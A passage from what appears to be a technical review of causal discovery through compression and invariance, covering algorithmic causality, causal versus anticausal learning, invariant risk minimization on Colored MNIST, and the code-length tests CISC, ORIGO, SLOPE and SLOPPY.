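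The gap grows from 90 bits with one country to 990 with ten, and each additional country adds another 100. A more efficient anticausal code could reduce its total to 1,810 bits, because all ten versions of P(Y) depend on the same q, but that is still almost twice the causal total.

Several environments also help where a single one does not. If the chance of a delay differs for each of the ten sending days, P(Y | X) takes 100 bits, and with one environment both factorizations take 190. With ten environments the totals depend on what changes:

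| What changes across ten environments | Causal code, one delay probability | Causal code, ten delay probabilities | Anticausal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 190 | 190 |
| Only P(X) | 910 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Only P(Y \| X) | 190 | 1,090 | 1,900 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

With ten delay probabilities, the causal code is shorter only when one piece changes across environments and the other stays the same. Repetition across environments can therefore replace simplicity of the mechanism. If both pieces change in every environment, the causal code is shorter only if the mechanism is simple, as with a single environment.

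More environments increase the saving in a way that more data from the same environment cannot. But as a share of the total, the saving depends mostly on how much data each environment contributes. At 4 bits per parcel, 100 parcels from each of ten countries add 4,000 bits to each code, and the anticausal total is about 20 percent longer. With a million parcels from each country, the difference is about 0.002 percent, the same as with a million parcels from one country. The causal factorization therefore matters most to a learner that sees many environments and only a little data from each.

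### A machine that stores and reuses mechanisms

These totals assume a code that can store a mechanism once and refer back to it. Liang and colleagues built a formal theory around such a code. Unlike Perry and colleagues, they don't assume that all environments share one causal graph. Without that assumption, a new environment may use none of the old mechanisms, and the probabilities alone cannot orient an arrow that independence tests leave undetermined. Liang and colleagues therefore compare programs that compute the probabilities and take the arrows from the shortest one.

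Each program works in three steps. It first lists mechanisms without tying them to particular variables, such as the rule that something falls with an acceleration of 9.8 m/s². It then attaches the mechanisms to variables, so that one rule can cover apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia. Finally, for each data point, it selects the mechanisms that apply and multiplies their probabilities. A standard procedure turns these probabilities into a code for the data, and the best program is the one with the smallest combined length of program and encoded data.

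The argument is restricted to such programs because no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes a usable code. The restricted programs avoid this problem and can still compute every distribution over a finite set of values to a chosen precision. The total length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, up to an additive constant.

Liang and colleagues say that X algorithmically causes Y if the chosen program contains a mechanism for Y given X and none for X given Y. For the parcels, the 910-bit program would make the sending day an algorithmic cause of the arrival day. Algorithmic causality is a property of the chosen program, which is not guaranteed to predict the effect of an intervention correctly. Liang and colleagues accept this and recommend the usual causal methods when scientists have data from randomized experiments.

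The theory also departs from the postulate that mechanisms share no information. Suppose X is normally distributed and Y equals X plus noise with the same variance as X. One number then describes part of both mechanisms, so Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate rules out X→Y. Liang and colleagues allow a program to contain such mechanisms because they care only about its total length.

None of their theorems about length compares the causal direction with the anticausal one. One shows that a factorized program can be much shorter than a single table of the whole joint distribution. Suppose there are three variables with 16 values each, in ten environments, and the first variable depends on only one of the other two, in a way that varies between environments. The full table has 40,960 entries. The factorized program has ten tables of 256 entries for the first variable, one shared table of 256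 entries for the other two, and ten probabilities for the environments, which makes 2,826 entries. Each entry in the factorized program needs extra digits to keep rounding errors from building up. If an entry takes 10 bits in the full table and 24 in the factorized program, the totals are about 410,000 and 68,000 bits.

This argument supports factorizing in general. The description is shorter because a dependence is missing and a table is shared across environments, and an anticausal factorization might also be shorter than the full table. With only two variables, the proof's conditions require them to be independent within each environment, so there is no causal direction to find.

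Another result concerns the reuse of mechanisms. Suppose a program has to assign one of M available mechanisms to each of N places, such as a version of P(X) to each environment. It can name a mechanism for every place, which takes N log₂ M bits. Or it can first list the k different mechanisms it will use, and then state which place gets which. Liang and colleagues proved that listing first is shorter when k is small compared with N and less than half of M, and that its advantage shrinks as k grows. With ten environments and 18 available mechanisms, their formula gives these lengths:

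| Different mechanisms used | Listing them first (bits) | Naming one for each environment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 42 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 |
| 4 | 33 | 42 |
| 7 | 43 | 42 |

The formula gives the same lengths for an anticausal factorization, so the direction matters only because of Perry and colleagues' result. If a single causal mechanism changes, the causal program can reuse the other one in every environment, while an anticausal program needs new versions of both its pieces. The case for the causal direction therefore depends on both results and on the changes being sparse.

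### Two small experiments

Liang and colleagues illustrated the theory on artificial data. In one experiment, X was a whole number from 0 to 17 whose average differed between environments, and Y was X plus normal noise with variance 1. The ten environments had ten samples each, and the averages took two, four or seven different values. The program could choose from 18 possible averages, from 1 to 18, and was given P(Y | X) in advance.

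When Liang and colleagues minimized only the bits for the data, they tended to recover the true number of different averages, and sometimes found more. They tended to get a simpler model when they also counted the bits for the program. In the case with seven true averages, the selected number rose as they increased the samples per environment from 5 to 400.

The lengths above explain this. Two of the seven averages were 10 and 12, each in one environment. With ten samples per environment, using 11 for both adds about 1.3 bits to the encoded data. Going from seven mechanisms to six shortens the program by about 1.8 bits, which counts double because the code must also specify where the program ends. Merging the two averages is wrong, but it saves more than 2 bits overall. With 400 samples per environment, the same merger adds about 50 bits, so the shortest code keeps the averages separate.

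When data are scarce, the shortest program thus tends to include too few mechanisms, so finding few changes in it is not good evidence that few mechanisms changed. This preference for fewer mechanisms can be useful when differences are small. For example, the acceleration of falling objects varies slightly between Europe and Asia, but the shortest program stores two values only if the data are precise enough for the second value to save more bits than it takes to store.

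The other experiment compared the causal and anticausal directions. In five environments, X was normally distributed and Y was a multiple of X plus normal noise, so both directions fit equally well within each environment. Across the environments, the variance of X took three different values, the multiple took three and the noise variance took two, so an exact causal description needs eight numbers. These settings imply that an exact anticausal description needs eleven, although two of them are nearly equal. With ten samples per environment, the description with the shortest total length again used fewer numbers than the true model. Liang and colleagues call X the algorithmic cause of Y in this setting, but they chose settings with sparse changes and ran only five repetitions. The experiment shows how the criterion works but gives little evidence of how often it would find the right direction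 in real data.

### Where the argument can fail

The result depends on the code because, unlike with Kolmogorov complexity, switching to another restricted machine can change the lengths by more than a constant. Liang and colleagues give the extreme example of a machine that writes every distribution as a full table. All models then have the same length, so the shortest total description comes from whichever model fits the data best, regardless of causal structure. A code could even make the anticausal direction shorter to describe. If Alice and Bob already share a short list of all the anticausal pieces for the ten countries, Alice can identify each piece in a few bits. Liang and colleagues conjecture that a good restricted machine ranks models in the same order as some universal computer, but they regard the preference between theories of causality as "fundamentally subjective".

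This matters for neural networks, because the network and its training procedure determine which models have short descriptions. Liang and colleagues suggest that a large language model has to compress its training data and may therefore have to learn algorithmic causality. They leave open whether such models store and reuse mechanisms.

Changes can also be dense. Before Christmas, the shop sends its parcels on different days and the carrier is slower, so P(X) and P(Y | X) both change. Hidden causes can also make changes dense even when the physics stays constant, as latitude can by changing the measured P(temperature | altitude). Perry and colleagues allow hidden common causes only if they are constant within each environment, but latitude is not constant within each one.

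They describe sparse mechanism shift as a hypothesis about causal systems that is hard to verify, and suggest that whether it holds depends on the level of description. In a description by microscopic physical laws, no mechanism changes. In a very coarse description, unmeasured causes affect everything, and all mechanisms change. They expect sparse changes somewhere in between. Dense changes may also look sparse if only a few are large enough to detect, and counting changes can still work in that case.

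The choice of variables is probably the most serious difficulty for machine learning. Altitude and temperature are natural variables for a causal graph, but pixels are not. When the light in a scene dims, one physical cause has changed, but almost every pixel gets darker. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that raw data of this kind do not directly reveal anything about causes. Likewise, the background shift in Waterbirds is sparse only for a learner that already represents the bird and the background separately.

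One response is to look for sparse changes in hidden variables that a model learns from the raw data. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to measurements of individual cells. In its model, each intervention shifts the averages of only some hidden components, and a mask of zeros and ones marks which. A shift in one component can still change many measurements.

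Hidden variables lengthen the description because the code must also specify how they produce the measurements. For photographs, that part is likely to be far longer than the description of the mechanisms that connect bird, background and label. If it is the same in every environment, the code includes it only once. But a different choice of hidden variables may make a different set of changes look sparse. The two-variable proof and the parcel totals both assume that the right variables are given.

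## Why the shortest joint model need not give the simplest predictor of a label

The argument so far concerns describing all the variables together. Most machine learning systems only predict one variable, the label, from the others, and never have to describe the inputs. The postulate of independent mechanisms implies that the causal factorization describes the joint distribution in the fewest bits, but it does not imply which function predicts the label in the fewest bits.

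Bayes' rule turns a program for the joint distribution into the best predictor of the label, so the shortest description of that predictor is at most a constant longer than that of the joint distribution. But a useful predictor can be far shorter. A joint model of Waterbirds has to describe birds, landscapes and how they appear in photographs, while a rule that predicts the label from whether the background is water or land can leave out nearly all of this.

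### Causal and anticausal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) divides prediction problems by causal direction. In causal prediction, the input causes the label, as when one predicts a town's temperature from its altitude. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the input. The paper's example is handwritten digit recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

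When the input causes the label, P(label | input) is a mechanism, and there is no reason for it to change when P(input) does. When the label causes the input, the mechanism is P(input | label), and P(label | input) can change whenever P(label) does, just as the chance that a cool town is high changed with the share of high towns. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(input | label) and combining it with P(label), as a generative classifier does, so that only P(label) has to be re-estimated when it changes.

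Whether a prediction problem is causal or anticausal depends on how the labels arose, and this is not always obvious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) includes a dialogue in which a fictional student argues that most image classification is causal, because people look at the pixels and then write down a label. By the same reasoning, predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray is anticausal, because the tumour was there before the X-ray was taken.

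The distinction has a testable consequence for semi-supervised learning, in which a learner receives extra inputs without labels. These improve its estimate of P(input). If the input causes the label, P(input) shares no information with P(label | input), so the extra inputs should not help. If the label causes the input, the two distributions share information, so the extra inputs may help. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results for 31 regression datasets, which they classified by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets they judged anticausal or confounded (p = 0.016, the smallest value that seven datasets can give in their test). In the nine they judged causal, there was no significant improvement (p = 0.65). The pattern matches the postulate's prediction, though the samples are small and the classification is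 partly subjective.

### Evidence from language data

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested the postulate on translations, where the original sentence is the cause and the translation is the effect. They made six datasets of 15,000 to 81,000 sentence pairs from parliamentary speeches and news articles whose original language is known. They estimated prequential code lengths with a language model for each text on its own and a translation model for one text given the other.

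| Original → translation | Original first (kilobits) | Translation first (kilobits) | Extra length of translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 | 17% |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 | 5% |
| English → French | 524 | 590 | 12% |
| French → English | 759 | 703 | −7% |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 | 7% |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 | 5% |

The causal order is shorter in five of the six datasets. For English with Spanish and for Spanish with French, reversing the direction of translation also reverses which order is shorter, so the result is not just due to one language being easier to encode. For English with French, starting with English is shorter whichever language the text was translated from. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small amount of data or the grammar and meaning that the texts share may explain this exception. They did not test for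 statistical significance because they knew of no reliable test.

However, the lengths do not look like comparable code lengths. The 81,000 English originals in the first dataset take 47 kilobits, or less than one bit per sentence, which is far too little for real text. Their Spanish translations take 106 kilobits on their own but 2,034 kilobits given the English, even though knowing the original should reduce the number of bits needed. Comparing the sums therefore amounts almost entirely to comparing the two translation models. That comparison also favours the causal direction in five of six datasets, but it is stronger evidence that forward translation is easier to learn than backward translation than it is that the whole causal description is shorter.

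Jin and colleagues also surveyed published language experiments. Unlabelled inputs improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). Adapting a model to a new kind of text improved performance by 5.18 points in causal tasks and 1.26 points in anticausal ones (p = 0.023), as one would expect if P(label | input) changes less in causal tasks. Jin and colleagues caution that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that the published results may be a biased selection. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* repeats these findings without independently checking them, and recommends recording the causal direction when collecting language data.

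### Colored MNIST

Even where the causal factorization is the shortest description, the best predictor may use a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, that shows this. They gave each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, and then flipped it with probability 25 percent to obtain the final label. They coloured each image red or green according to the final label, but reversed the colour in 20 percent of images in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment.

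Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 percent of the time in the test environment.

If a learner pools equal amounts of data from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 85 percent of the time. Encoding 10,000 labels then takes about 6,100 bits given the colour and 8,100 bits given the shape. Colour is also much easier to describe than the shapes of ten digits, so fit and simplicity both favour the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, only simplicity favours the spurious feature, because the bird predicts the label better than the background does.

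Weakening the preference for simplicity would not solve this. A learner that used both features optimally would need only 0.51 bits per label, and it would still follow colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to one bit for shape and one for colour and worked out the best pooled predictor. When shape and colour indicate the same label, it gives that label a probability of 94 percent. When they disagree, it gives the label that matches the colour a probability of 65 percent. It therefore always chooses the label that matches the colour, and is wrong 90 percent of the time in the test environment. There it needs 1.99 bits per label, about twice as many as a predictor that gives each label a probability of one half.

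Now suppose the code also states which environment each image comes from and describes all the variables. The causal order is shape, label, colour, and only P(colour | label) changes between environments. Since both shapes and both colours are about equally common, the causal description needs one number for how often labels are flipped and one per environment for how often colours are reversed. A description that starts with shape and colour and then predicts the label needs three numbers per environment: how often shape and colour agree, how often the label matches the colour when they agree, and how often it does when they disagree. For two environments, the causal description needs three numbers and the other needs six. For ten, they need 11 and 30.

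The joint code thus isolates the one piece that changes, as the theory predicts. It does not settle whether the label causes the colour, because the labels are balanced and P(label | colour) could therefore replace P(colour | label) without lengthening the code. This is an exact cancellation of the kind that faithfulness rules out. Predicting the label from this joint model still means using colour. In the environment where colour is right 80 percent of the time, it gives odds of four to one for its label, against three to one from shape. In the other training environment, colour gives odds of nine to one, so in both environments the model predicts the label indicated by colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

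Knowing the environment can even make colour the better predictor. Suppose a third training environment of the same size has colour right only 10 percent of the time. In the pooled data, colour is right 60 percent of the time and encoding each label from it takes 0.97 bits, so shape predicts better. A learner that knows the environment can reverse the colour rule in the third one, which lowers the average to 0.55 bits per label, and colour predicts better again. Diverse environments therefore favour the invariant feature only if the predictor has to use the same rule in all of them.

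In a new environment, the joint model has no value for P(colour | label). If it uses the average of the training environments, its predictions follow colour. If it treats the new value as unknown, and as likely to reverse the colours as not, colour carries no information about the first label, and the prediction depends only on shape. Selecting the invariant feature therefore requires the further step of discarding whatever depends on a changing mechanism.

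With enough labelled images from the test environment, we could re-estimate the one number that changed in the joint model and then use both shape and colour, at 0.40 bits per label instead of 0.81 for shape alone. Discarding colour makes sense when the predictor has to work in a new environment before any labels from it are available.

### Invariant prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this step into a statistical procedure. If no environment changes the label's own mechanism, the label's distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The procedure tests every subset of the input variables to see whether its relation to the label is the same in all environments. It returns only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

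If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5 percent of the time, the procedure returns a variable that is not a direct cause at most 5 percent of the time. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test at least 95 percent of the time, and when it does, any variable common to all the passing subsets must be a direct cause.

The procedure is conservative. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no variables. It also has to test about a million subsets for 20 variables, and each added variable doubles that number, which makes it unusable for images.

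A linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much accuracy can be lost by requiring a predictor to stay the same across environments. The label Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and the effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. The best predictor from X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and its mean squared error is about 1 in both. The best predictor from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments, but its mean squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. It does better than the other predictor only when something disturbs X₂, because the other predictor's error can then grow without limit.

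Peters and colleagues' method would reject even X₁ here, because it requires the noise in Y to be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a criterion that tolerates changes in this noise and also works on raw images.

### Invariant risk minimization

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. Among such pairs, it chooses the one with the lowest total loss:

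minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in each environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps the colour fails this condition, because the best classifier is more confident in one environment than in the other. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies it. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the aim as discarding all correlations that are specific to an environment.

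Finding such a representation exactly is very hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty is positive if scaling all outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment. A colour rule with the pooled confidence of 85 percent incurs a penalty because that confidence is too low for one environment and too high for the other, while a shape rule with a confidence of 75 percent incurs none. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

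A network trained the standard way, by minimizing average loss on the pooled data, reached 87.4 percent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test environment. A network trained with IRM reached 70.8 and 66.9 percent. A network given only grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5 and 73.0 percent. IRM thus removed most of the dependence on colour but, as expected, lowered training accuracy.

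### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Accuracy in the training environments is a poor guide for choosing λ and the other settings, because models can raise it by using colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) held out each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8 percent on the held-out environment and ordinary training averaged 52.0 percent. When they chose by accuracy on the held-out environment, which requires labels that nobody has in practice, IRM reached 70.2 percent and ordinary training 58.5 percent. Averaged across their seven image datasets, none of the eight alternatives they tested beat ordinary training by more than about a point.

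*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using a different training method. Models with the same loss in the training environments had widely different losses when tested in the environment with reversed colours.

Another weakness of IRM is that its penalty depends on only one number per environment. Kamath and colleagues give a two-bit example in which shape predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time. Colour does so 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. Exact IRM does not use colour and has a test loss of 0.18. The penalized version still uses colour, even with an unlimited penalty weight, and has a test loss of 0.38, which is worse than the 0.28 of ordinary training. All three methods predict the same labels, so their losses differ because of how confident the predictions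 are.

Adding environments does not help in this example. With squared loss, the penalty is zero when the average squared output equals the average product of output and label. Both averages are linear in the reliability of colour, so if they are equal at two reliabilities, they are equal at all of them. A predictor that uses colour and has zero penalty in two environments therefore has zero penalty in every environment.

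In other cases the number of environments is the main obstacle. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label produces both invariant features and features whose distribution varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM needs more environments than varying dimensions to find the best invariant predictor, even with unlimited data from each environment. With too few environments, some predictors that use only the varying features have a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

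For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can look nearly invariant on all the training data and still behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. They extended these results to several alternatives to IRM.

Anticausal problems raise a further difficulty if the share of each label varies across environments. Suppose a shape feature matches the label 75 percent of the time, whichever label it is. If the labels are balanced, an image with the shape for label 1 has that label 75 percent of the time. If 90 percent of images have label 1, this rises to 96 percent. Under IRM, this would be a failure of invariance, although P(shape | label) has not changed. Colored MNIST and the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by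 keeping P(label) fixed.

Finally, the strength of the spurious correlation must differ between the training environments. If colour were right 85 percent of the time in both, IRM's condition would not rule it out. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this requirement for IRM on text, and its experiments vary the strength of the spurious correlations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a representation can also satisfy the condition by becoming uninformative. In experiments reported in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), more diverse environments helped both IRM and ordinary training, but helped IRM more on the worst group. The benefit is less clear outside such designed tests. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM gained little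 over ordinary training.

### The cost of inverting a joint model

Predicting a cause from its effect also requires inverting the causal model, which can be much harder than using it directly. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a label Y and an input X that equals Y plus noise, where Y and the noise are both uniformly distributed. Let Y range from 0 to 1 and the noise from 0 to ½. The average X for a given Y is Y + ¼. The average Y for a given X takes three formulas: X/2 when X is below ½, X − ¼ when it is between ½ and 1, and X/2 + ¼ when it is above 1. If the distribution of Y changes, these three formulas generally change, but the formula for the average X does not.

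Jin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Applying the cipher twice restores the original text, so without noise both directions are equally hard. They then added noise to whichever text was the effect by masking, moving and inserting words or characters. When English was the cause, a network that predicted the effect scored 19.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, while a network that predicted the cause scored 7.8. The network predicting the cause had to undo the noise, which the other network could leave out of its output.

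In principle, the joint model plus Bayes' rule is still a short description of the backward predictor. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Suppose a model generates an image from a label and 100 hidden yes-or-no settings for things like lighting and posture. Computing P(image | label) directly requires summing over about 10³⁰ combinations of settings. A short program can specify this sum, but no computer could finish it. A network that approximates the answer quickly may need many more weights than the joint model, unless the problem has structure that allows a shortcut.

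Invariant prediction still requires inverting the process that generates the image from hidden features. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the best invariant predictor first recovers the hidden features from the image and then discards those that vary across environments. A predictor that uses a spurious feature may not need this inversion if the feature is easy to read off the image, as colour is.

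The invariant rule can require large weights even when it predicts the label from its cause. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a linear problem in which predicting the label from its cause takes weights of total size one million, while predicting it from its effect takes weights of at most a millionth. When a model has more weights than training examples, the usual training methods tend to find solutions with small weights. They therefore tend to predict from the effect, although only the label's relation to its cause is the same in every environment.

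## Tests by compression on pairs with known causal direction

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexities in the inequality between the causal and anticausal sums, but anyone can measure the length of an actual code. As Marx and Vreeken recount, Janzing and Schölkopf sketched a test along these lines without trying it. Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *ORIGO*, made it practical. For a list x of measurements of X and the matching list y, they add four lengths in bits:

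L(X→Y) = L(model of X) + L(x | model of X) + L(model of Y given X) + L(y | x, model of Y given X)

They compute L(Y→X) in the same way with X and Y swapped, and infer that X causes Y if L(X→Y) is smaller. A tie leaves the pair undecided, and a larger difference means more confidence in the decision. The test assumes that one variable causes the other and that nothing else causes both.

Marx and Vreeken's theorem links such scores to the postulate of independent mechanisms, but it assumes the best possible codes. Each practical method below instead uses its own restricted class of models.

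### Discrete data

CISC, short for causal inference by stochastic complexity, is a method for variables with a limited number of values. Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, encode n observations of a variable with m possible values in

n × H + log₂ R(m, n)

bits. H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, so the first term is what the data would cost if the receiver already knew those frequencies. The second term is the price of not knowing them. R(m, n) adds up, over every possible list of n values, the highest probability that any set of frequencies could give that list. For two yes-or-no observations there are four lists. The two uniform ones can reach probability 1 and the two mixed ones ¼, so R(2, 2) is 2.5. This avoids having to choose a precision for each frequency, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess over the best model in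 the class. To encode Y given X, CISC splits the values of Y into one group for each value of X and adds up the lengths for the groups.

Suppose a doctor tosses a coin for each of eight patients to decide who gets a drug. Four patients get it, and two of them recover. None of the other four recovers. The coin decided the treatment, so treatment must be the cause. R is 2.5 for a group of two patients, 3.22 for four, 3.77 for six and 4.25 for eight, which gives these lengths:

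| Part of the code | Treatment first (bits) | Recovery first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First variable, data | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| First variable, price of unknown frequencies | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Second variable, data | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Second variable, price of unknown frequencies | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Total | 17.5 | 17.3 |

CISC would return recovery as the cause of treatment, by a margin of only 0.13 bits. The data take 12 bits to encode in either order, because both orders give the observed pairs the same probability. Only the R terms differ, and they depend on the sizes of the groups, not on how treatment relates to recovery. If the two patients who recovered had both been untreated, the margin would still be 0.13 bits in the same direction.

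The same cancellation happens for any discrete data. CISC's decision therefore depends only on how often each value of X and each value of Y occurs, and shuffling the Y values among the X values would not change it. For two yes-or-no variables, CISC always picks the one with the more uneven split as the cause. Because it gives the same answer for every P(Y | X) that produces the same frequencies of Y, it cannot detect whether P(X) and P(Y | X) share information.

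The reason is CISC's model class, which allows every value of X its own arbitrary set of probabilities for Y. With m values of X and k values of Y, describing the pair takes mk − 1 numbers in either direction. A simple mechanism, such as the constant chance of a parcel's delay, therefore cannot shorten the code, although the theoretical advantage of the causal direction came from that kind of simplicity.

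Budhathoki and Vreeken tested CISC on artificial pairs in which the effect was a function of the cause plus noise. It matched or beat two other methods for six of the seven kinds of cause distribution. But adding noise usually gives the effect more distinct values than the cause, and CISC can use that difference to pick the cause. With 1,000 observations spread evenly over five values of one variable and twenty of the other, it picks the five-valued variable as the cause by a margin of about 15 bits, whatever the relation between them.

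In *Accurate Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (2018), Budhathoki and Vreeken acknowledged that nobody had shown practical versions of the test to be identifiable, meaning certain to find the right direction given unlimited data. They proposed a method that is identifiable under certain conditions and reported nearly 100 percent accuracy on artificial and real data. However, they assumed additive noise, so their results support that assumption more directly than they support independent mechanisms.

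### Binary data

ORIGO can exploit simple mechanisms because its models are decision trees. The data are columns of zeros and ones, and each column has its own tree. The tree branches on the values of other columns, and each leaf gives the probability that the entry is 1. To compute L(X→Y), ORIGO allows the trees for X to branch only on other columns of X, while the trees for Y may branch on columns of both X and Y.

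Each node of a tree takes 1 bit to mark it as a question or a leaf. A question takes another log₂ k bits to name one of the k columns, and a leaf that covers r rows takes another log₂ R(2, r) bits, with the same R as in CISC. The search starts with single-leaf trees, repeatedly adds the question that saves the most bits, and stops when no question saves any. With six columns and 1,000 rows, a first question that splits the rows in half adds about 9 bits to the description of the tree, so the search adds the question only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than that.

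On artificial data with three columns for X and three for Y, ORIGO's accuracy rose towards 90 percent as the dependence between the columns grew. Decision trees had generated these data, so ORIGO's model class fitted them well. ORIGO is harder to apply to measurements such as altitude, because one must first divide them into intervals and make each interval a column. Budhathoki and Vreeken found that the results depend on how one divides the measurements, and they left finding a method that preserves the causal relation to future work.

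### Continuous data

Marx (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery*, describes two methods developed with Vreeken that don't need such cuts. The first, SLOPE, rescales both variables to between 0 and 1. It encodes x as if all values were equally likely, which takes −log₂ τ bits per value, where τ is the smallest gap between two recorded values. To encode y, it fits a curve that predicts Y from X, choosing among straight lines, quadratics, cubics, exponentials, logarithms and reciprocals. It then encodes the type of curve, the coefficients to four digits, and the deviations from the curve, which it models with a normal distribution.

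Some values of X may occur many times, as ages do when recorded in whole years. For each repeated value, SLOPE sorts the matching values of Y, spaces them evenly along an interval and fits a second, local curve to them. It keeps the local curve only if doing so shortens the whole code.

Marx points out that the choice of τ does not matter, because it adds the same number of bits in both directions. The rescaling does matter. Suppose a straight line is the best fit in both directions. The typical deviation from the line is then the standard deviation of the predicted variable times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Since r is the same in both directions, it cancels, and apart from the cost of the coefficients the difference between the two codes is

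L(X→Y) − L(Y→X) = n log₂(s_Y / s_X)

where s is a variable's standard deviation divided by its range. SLOPE therefore infers that X causes Y if X is more spread out within its range than Y is.

If 1,000 pairs have X spread evenly over its range (s_X = 0.29) and Y bunched in the middle (s_Y = 0.20), SLOPE's code for X→Y is about 530 bits shorter than its code for Y→X. Adding a single faulty reading that doubles the range of X halves s_X, and the code for Y→X is then the shorter one, by about 450 bits. Rescaling both variables to the same standard deviation instead would make the two codes almost equally long.

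The ratio s has some connection to causation. Adding normally distributed noise to an evenly spread cause lengthens the tails of the effect, which lowers its s. A curved function can also concentrate the effect's values where the curve is flat. But SLOPE does not test whether P(X) and P(Y | X) share information. It uses the same uniform code for whichever variable it encodes first, so it never measures how complex P(X) and P(Y) are.

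*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* includes simulated sets of 100 pairs, generated by drawing the distribution of the cause and the function from cause to effect separately at random. The three sets without a hidden common cause provide a direct check, because the principle of independent mechanisms holds in them by construction. Marx ranked SLOPE's decisions by confidence and averaged its accuracy over all cut-offs. The average was about 50 percent for each of these sets, no better than chance. SLOPER, a version that combines several types of curve, averaged 96 percent on the set with little noise and 75 and 77 percent on the other two, which suggests that low noise helps a great deal. Marx attributes the improvement over SLOPE to the richer curves, which fit the simulated functions better.

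SLOPPY, the second method, is a response to the criticism that SLOPE comes with no guarantee. It drops the description of each coefficient and charges a fixed amount per parameter:

n log(average squared error) + penalty × number of parameters

Marx proved that, under several assumptions, the causal direction gets the better score when the noise is close to zero. One assumption is that the function is not a straight line, because a straight line gives both directions the same score. Another is that the anticausal function needs at least as many parameters as the causal one.

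Whether this last assumption holds depends on how one writes the functions. If Y = X³, predicting Y from X takes one coefficient. Predicting X from Y also takes one if the allowed curves include cube roots, but it takes several terms if only polynomials are allowed. The choice of allowed curves can therefore create or remove an asymmetry in the same data. Marx has no proof that the assumption holds in general, but sees strong signs that it holds in many real settings. For example, general polynomials above the fourth degree have no algebraic inverse, and X + sin X has no elementary one.

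The size of the penalty also matters. Marx used two standard penalties, the Akaike criterion (AIC), which adds 2 per parameter, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC), which adds log n per parameter for n observations. With 1,000 observations, the BIC penalty is at least three times as large. Over nine simulated data sets and one real one, SLOPPY averaged 81 percent accuracy. With no penalty, it used over 140 parameters on average instead of 5, and accuracy fell to 60 percent, although Marx also changed the scaling for that comparison.

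SLOPPY identified the correct causal direction for every pair in two sets with nonlinear functions and additive noise, which satisfied its assumptions. It did poorly on a set in which the amount of noise varied with the cause. An independent mechanism can produce noise of either kind, so the difference suggests that SLOPPY responds to the form of the noise.

### The Tübingen pairs

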